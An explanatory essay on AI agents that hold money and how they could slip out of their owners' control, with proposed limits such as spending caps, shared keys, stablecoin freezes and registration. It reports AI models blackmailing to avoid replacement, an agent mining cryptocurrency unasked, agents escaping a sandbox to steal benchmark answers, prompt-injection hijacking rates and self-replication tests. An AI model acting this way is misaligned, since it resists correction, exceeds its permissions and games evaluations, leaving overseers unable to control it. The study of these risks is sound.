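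An AI that manages other people's money could become a major owner itself by reinvesting its fees. Suppose the law let an AI manager keep 1% of a fund every year and invest it in the same assets. If the clients neither added nor withdrew money, the manager would own half of the total after 69 years, even though both sides earned the same return. Human managers also charge fees, but they spend much of what they earn. Clients could prevent this by moving to a cheaper manager, if one existed and the AI let them withdraw their money.

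## How AI-held resources could escape control, and what limits them

Clients can leave an AI fund manager only if it returns their money when they ask. An AI agent built to do almost any job might have a reason to refuse, because most jobs are easier with more money.

### Why a chess robot might rob a bank

Omohundro (2008) predicted in *The basic AI drives* that almost any system with goals would try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took steps to prevent this. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and lessons, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

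The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. Some things, such as money and staying switched on, make success more likely for a wide range of goals, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that wanted money would cause a catastrophe only if it also wanted enough power to take control from humanity permanently, and cared too little about that outcome to hold back.

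Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. Its power in a state *s* is how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- V(s) is the total reward from the best course of action starting in s.
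- R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future.
- γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and sets how much each step counts compared with the one before.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently into one of three activities. Its goals are random, so the reward for each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Shutting down has an average reward of 0.5, while the best of the three activities has an average of 0.75. These averages are also the agent's power in each position, whatever the discount factor γ. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best one, so staying on is the better choice for three-quarters of possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to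 accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 97 activities and the outside world has three, the same counting implies that 97% of possible goals favor Dreamland and that developers could make most agents safe by telling them about it. If a sensible agent would instead see the 97 activities as much the same, the number of options doesn't predict what it will choose, and the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown disappears.

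The model also gives little information about how much power an agent would want. In the example, going from three activities to seven raises the agent's power from 0.75 to 0.875, while going from seven to 99 adds only another 0.115. An agent might not risk conflict with its owner for such a small gain. A goal without a natural limit, such as selling as many reports as possible, is more dangerous because the agent could always use more resources.

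Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the weaker claim that if an agent is good at pursuing its goals but we don't know what they are, power will probably be useful to it. But this often doesn't predict what the agent will do, because a data center and a newspaper give different kinds of power, and the choice between them depends on what the agent wants. The prediction is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of near-total power, which would help with almost any goal. The argument is a good reason to watch the spending of an agent with $9,000, such as the report seller, but it doesn't reliably predict that the agent will try to seize power.

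### What money adds

An owner can usually stop an agent by no longer paying for its compute, but not if the agent can pay for it itself. The report seller's $9,000 would cover its $7,000 monthly costs for about 39 days without any sales, and $84,000 would last a year. As long as it earned a surplus, it could keep running indefinitely after the consultant died or lost interest.

An agent with money can also hire people. A technician can replace a failed server, and a lawyer can contest an order to close the business. The agent couldn't be the lawyer's client, but a company it manages could, and even a losing case might take months. The people an agent pays gain an interest in keeping it running. The report seller's compute provider and human checker together receive $7,000 a month, which they would lose if somebody shut the seller down.

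But wealth is less useful to an agent outside the legal system. Pearson points out that chips, electricity and human labor come from sellers who want ordinary money and sell through channels the law can reach. Without access to banks and courts, a rich agent would find it hard to buy property or enforce a contract.

### Four ways to lose control

An owner can lose control of an agent's money because the owner is careless, an outsider hijacks the agent, or the agent is misaligned. An agent can also become ownerless, meaning it keeps running and holding assets though no identifiable person owns or controls it. These cases can overlap, since an owner's carelessness makes hijacking easier.

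The best evidence of carelessness comes from real deployments. Mona spent Andon Labs' money on 3,000 rubber gloves for the Stockholm café, though nobody had attacked it or given it a bad goal. Pearson describes a less supervised example, the OpenClaw bots, which anyone can run on their own computer with almost any AI model. Their default instructions begin, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". Pearson says thousands of people have released such bots with much the same settings, so luck may determine whose bot does harm.

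Evidence on hijacking comes mostly from tests. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) reported on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers placed malicious instructions in material that the agent read while doing a job for its user. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Developers have improved their defenses since then, but an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day gives attackers many attempts.

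Evidence of misalignment comes from tests, a training run and real-world events. In a June 2025 test called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. Some models from every developer blackmailed an executive or leaked documents when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. Anthropic had deliberately left few harmless options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

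Anthropic's test weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But in Anthropic's test, some models acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, so a model's answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how it will act.

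The developers of ROME, the agent in the training run, are a group linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported in *Let It Flow* (2025) that ROME had used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked, which they discovered after security alerts from their servers. This looks a lot like Omohundro's chess robot, but the developers describe the mining as a side effect of training ROME to use tools, and nothing suggests that it had a plan for the money.

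According to Pearson, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 got out of their restricted environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. The agents took information instead of money, and their only apparent aim was a high score. Hugging Face also knew whom to blame, since OpenAI had both built the agents and set them the task.

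An ownerless agent would be harder to deal with. Pearson lists several ways one could arise. A person might release an agent deliberately, or die while it is still running. Its only owner on paper might be a shell company with no assets. One agent might start another, which starts a third, until nobody can connect the last one to a person.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI models can obtain money and compute, copy themselves and keep running. The best models could do many of the separate steps, such as renting compute, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that none was yet a credible threat. Models have become much more capable since then, so that conclusion may no longer hold. There is little real-world evidence, and even Sovra, the AI cartoonist, has a known builder.

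### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's account of the attack. The hackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June an engineer downloaded a programming tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they invited another engineer to interview for a job at a fake company and sent him a coding test containing malware.

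On October 20, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's payments. Within four minutes they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and others. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

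People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their software. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Zhao has an obvious interest in this explanation because it would apply to any exchange.

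Ori Segal, who heads a security company, thinks the only new element was that the hackers used the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says of the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, that "none of it required a model". The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made decisions about moving the stolen money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

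Some commentators treated the theft mainly as a warning about AI hacking. The expert in Sinkewicz (2026), *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, spoke several days before Binance explained what had happened. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, also expects AI to make such thefts worse. They may be right about the future, but Segal's account fits this theft better. The internal tool mattered less if the hackers could have reached the two developers without it, but that is hard for an outsider to judge.

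The theft is only a partial example of a hijacked agent, because nothing in Binance's account suggests that the AI tool had a wallet. The tool helped the hackers reach people whose computers led to the money. A company that limits what its agents can spend but not which systems they can reach could lose money in the same way.

### Control that people give away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody hijacks an agent and no agent turns against its owner. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. People losing economic power will also find it harder to defend themselves through politics, because the companies replacing them will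 have more money for lobbying.

Each step can be lawful and sensible. Suppose the consultant spends 10 hours a month approving the report seller's purchases. At $50 an hour, this costs $500 and prevents $100 of bad purchases, so the consultant stops. A rival who keeps checking has $400 a month in extra costs and eventually stops too. After a few years, neither knows the suppliers well enough to take over again. Both still own their businesses, but exercising control has become expensive.

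Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of delegation among users of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of routinely approving each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise a good assistant, and it becomes a loss of control only if people stop watching or can no longer understand what they see.

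Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. An owner could ask a loyal AI adviser whether they were giving away too much. Kulveit and colleagues think loyal AI systems would not be enough, because competition could still push every owner to delegate more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect companies to keep control of AI because poorly controlled systems are bad for business, and they predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

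These replies work best for people who own something. A shareholder with a loyal adviser can replace a bad manager. A warehouse worker whose job disappears loses bargaining power without delegating anything, and an adviser can't restore it. The worker's remaining protection is political. Kulveit and colleagues are most persuasive about people in this position, although they can't say how quickly the change would happen or whether voters would stop it.

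### Six limits and the cases they reach

The usual limits on an agent's money do little to prevent gradual loss of control, because the people who set them can relax them whenever they benefit from doing so. These limits work better against the other four problems.

| Limit | Careless owner | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent | Ownerless agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Yes | Yes | Partly | Slows it down | Missed purchases |
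| Shared keys | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the key holders pay attention | Yes, while another key holder is active | Delay and staff time |
| Freezing stablecoins | Rarely | Yes, if fast enough | Partly | Yes, for stablecoins | Innocent people's money |
| Registration and IDs | Yes, by finding the owner | Partly | Partly | By excluding it | Paperwork and privacy |
| Checks by compute sellers | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes, if it rents compute | Expensive for small customers |
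| Insurance | Yes | Yes | Pays victims | Only if sellers demand it | Premiums and less careful owners |

**Spending caps.** A daily cap limits the total loss only if somebody is watching, because the most an agent can lose is the cap multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. With a cap of $200, that is $1,400 if the owner checks weekly and $6,000 if they check every 30 days. An ownerless agent has no such maximum, because nobody checks. A cap also covers only the account it applies to, and an agent can do plenty of harm for less than $200. Caps block good purchases as well as bad ones.

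**Shared keys.** A wallet can require more than one signature. Suppose the report-selling agent, the consultant and an accountant each hold a key, and any payment needs two of the three. The agent can spend only if a human agrees. If each human is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are unavailable 0.25% of the time, so the agent rarely has to wait. Requiring all three signatures would delay almost 10% of payments. If the consultant dies, the accountant can still refuse to sign, which keeps the money from becoming ownerless. The arrangement doesn't protect the money if the humans approve everything without looking, or if one intruder can reach all the keys.

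Shared keys can also let a group freeze funds in an emergency. In April, nine of the 12 members of a security council for Arbitrum, a blockchain network, signed an order to freeze $72 million linked to North Korean hackers, according to Zippfeed. They succeeded because the money stayed in one place long enough for them to coordinate. Nine people would not have had time to sign an order in the first four minutes at Binance.

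The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the tokens at an address without knowing who controls it, so freezing is one of the few limits that directly reach an ownerless agent. *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that after the Binance theft, these two issuers froze that amount within roughly an hour. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts Circle's part at $823 million and Tether's at more than $1.5 billion. By November 3, exchanges, issuers and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

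Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the Binance thieves had turned about $175 million into bitcoin by November 7. Freezing also gives private companies a lot of discretion. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that not all the wallets the issuers targeted belonged to hackers. Kubinec (2026), in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*, reports that critics attacked Circle in April for failing to freeze money from another hack. Issuers that wait for a court order will often be too late, but acting sooner means freezing more innocent people's money.

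**Registration and IDs.** A register could link each agent to a person or company, so that a victim knows whom to sue. If hackers took over a registered agent, the register would identify its owner but not the hackers. An ownerless agent has nobody to register it, so a register could only help others exclude it. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, whom Pearson quotes, compares such an agent to a ship that sails under no country's flag. Authorities may treat a stateless ship as unlawful without first finding its owner, and companies could likewise refuse to serve an unregistered agent. Pearson suggests going further and making anyone who trades with an unregistered agent liable for the harm it does.

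That would be a powerful incentive, but it would be hard on small sellers. A provider charging one cent for a copper price would have to check every buyer's registration or risk a lawsuit over something the buyer did elsewhere. Pearson also expects registration to work mainly on agents inclined to obey the law anyway. If registration requires an agent to put up money, an ownerless agent would have to borrow it or earn it while unregistered, so the rule depends on agents already being able to do business without registering.

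**Checks by compute sellers.** Every agent needs compute, so the companies that rent it out are well placed to check identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Models struggled with identity checks in RepliBench, which suggests that such checks are a real obstacle, or at least were in 2025.

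The burden of a check depends on the size of the customer's bill. If a check costs $20, it adds 0.3% to the report seller's first $6,000 bill but is four times the price of a $5 rental. A government could exempt small rentals, but agents with modest needs would then escape the check. The checks also miss agents that run on privately owned computers or use sellers in countries without such a rule. They do little about hijacked agents, because the owners have already passed the check.

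**Insurance.** An agent that owns $50,000 can't pay for $200,000 of damage. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, because raising a penalty it already can't pay doesn't deter it further. Pearson compares agents to drivers, who must carry insurance because few could pay for a serious accident. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, the expected cost is $2,000 a year. An insurer might cover it for $2,500 a year, which the agent could raise much more easily than another $150,000 of capital. Governments could require insurance for renting compute, which would give insurers a reason to investigate how safe each agent is.

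Premiums encourage safety only if an agent's history of claims follows it, and insured owners may become less careful. If 1,000 businesses run the same model, one flaw could cause 1,000 losses of $200,000 each in the same week, a total of $200 million, when the insurer has collected only $2.5 million in premiums. Money also can't undo some harms. As Pearson notes, an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records can't pay to make them private again.

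### Easier to trace or harder to stop?

Registration could just identify an agent or also give it legal status, which Leibo and colleagues consider useful for ownerless agents. Pearson adds that an agent with property might want a good reputation, because people prefer to trade with sellers who keep their promises.

Rajagopalan's claim that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates" is too strong if agents need money to keep running. Agents in *AI Agent Economics* did, and removing the consequences of running out changed how they behaved. But Pearson worries that an agent might treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and concludes that financial penalties would probably not improve the behavior of a thoroughly misaligned agent.

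Legal status would also help an agent defend itself. Today the consultant can switch off the report seller at any time, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its wallet within an hour. If the agent were a legal person, its lawyers could argue that nobody may take its money or shut it down without a hearing. Companies already have similar protections, and courts still freeze their assets in emergencies, so an agent with legal status could still be stopped. But stopping it would take longer, and an agent can do a great deal during a few weeks of legal argument. Delaware's draft avoids some of this delay by letting the secretary of state suspend a participant immediately.

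Tracing an agent doesn't require giving it legal status, just as police can find a car's owner from its license plate. Courts could also seize an ownerless agent's money without it, as suits against ships show. Legal status is more useful for giving an agent a reason to cooperate, which is central to Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade can prevent conflict between humans and AIs. But that argument concerns AIs that could resist a shutdown. For agents that people can still switch off, registration without property rights would provide most of the tracing without making them harder to stop.
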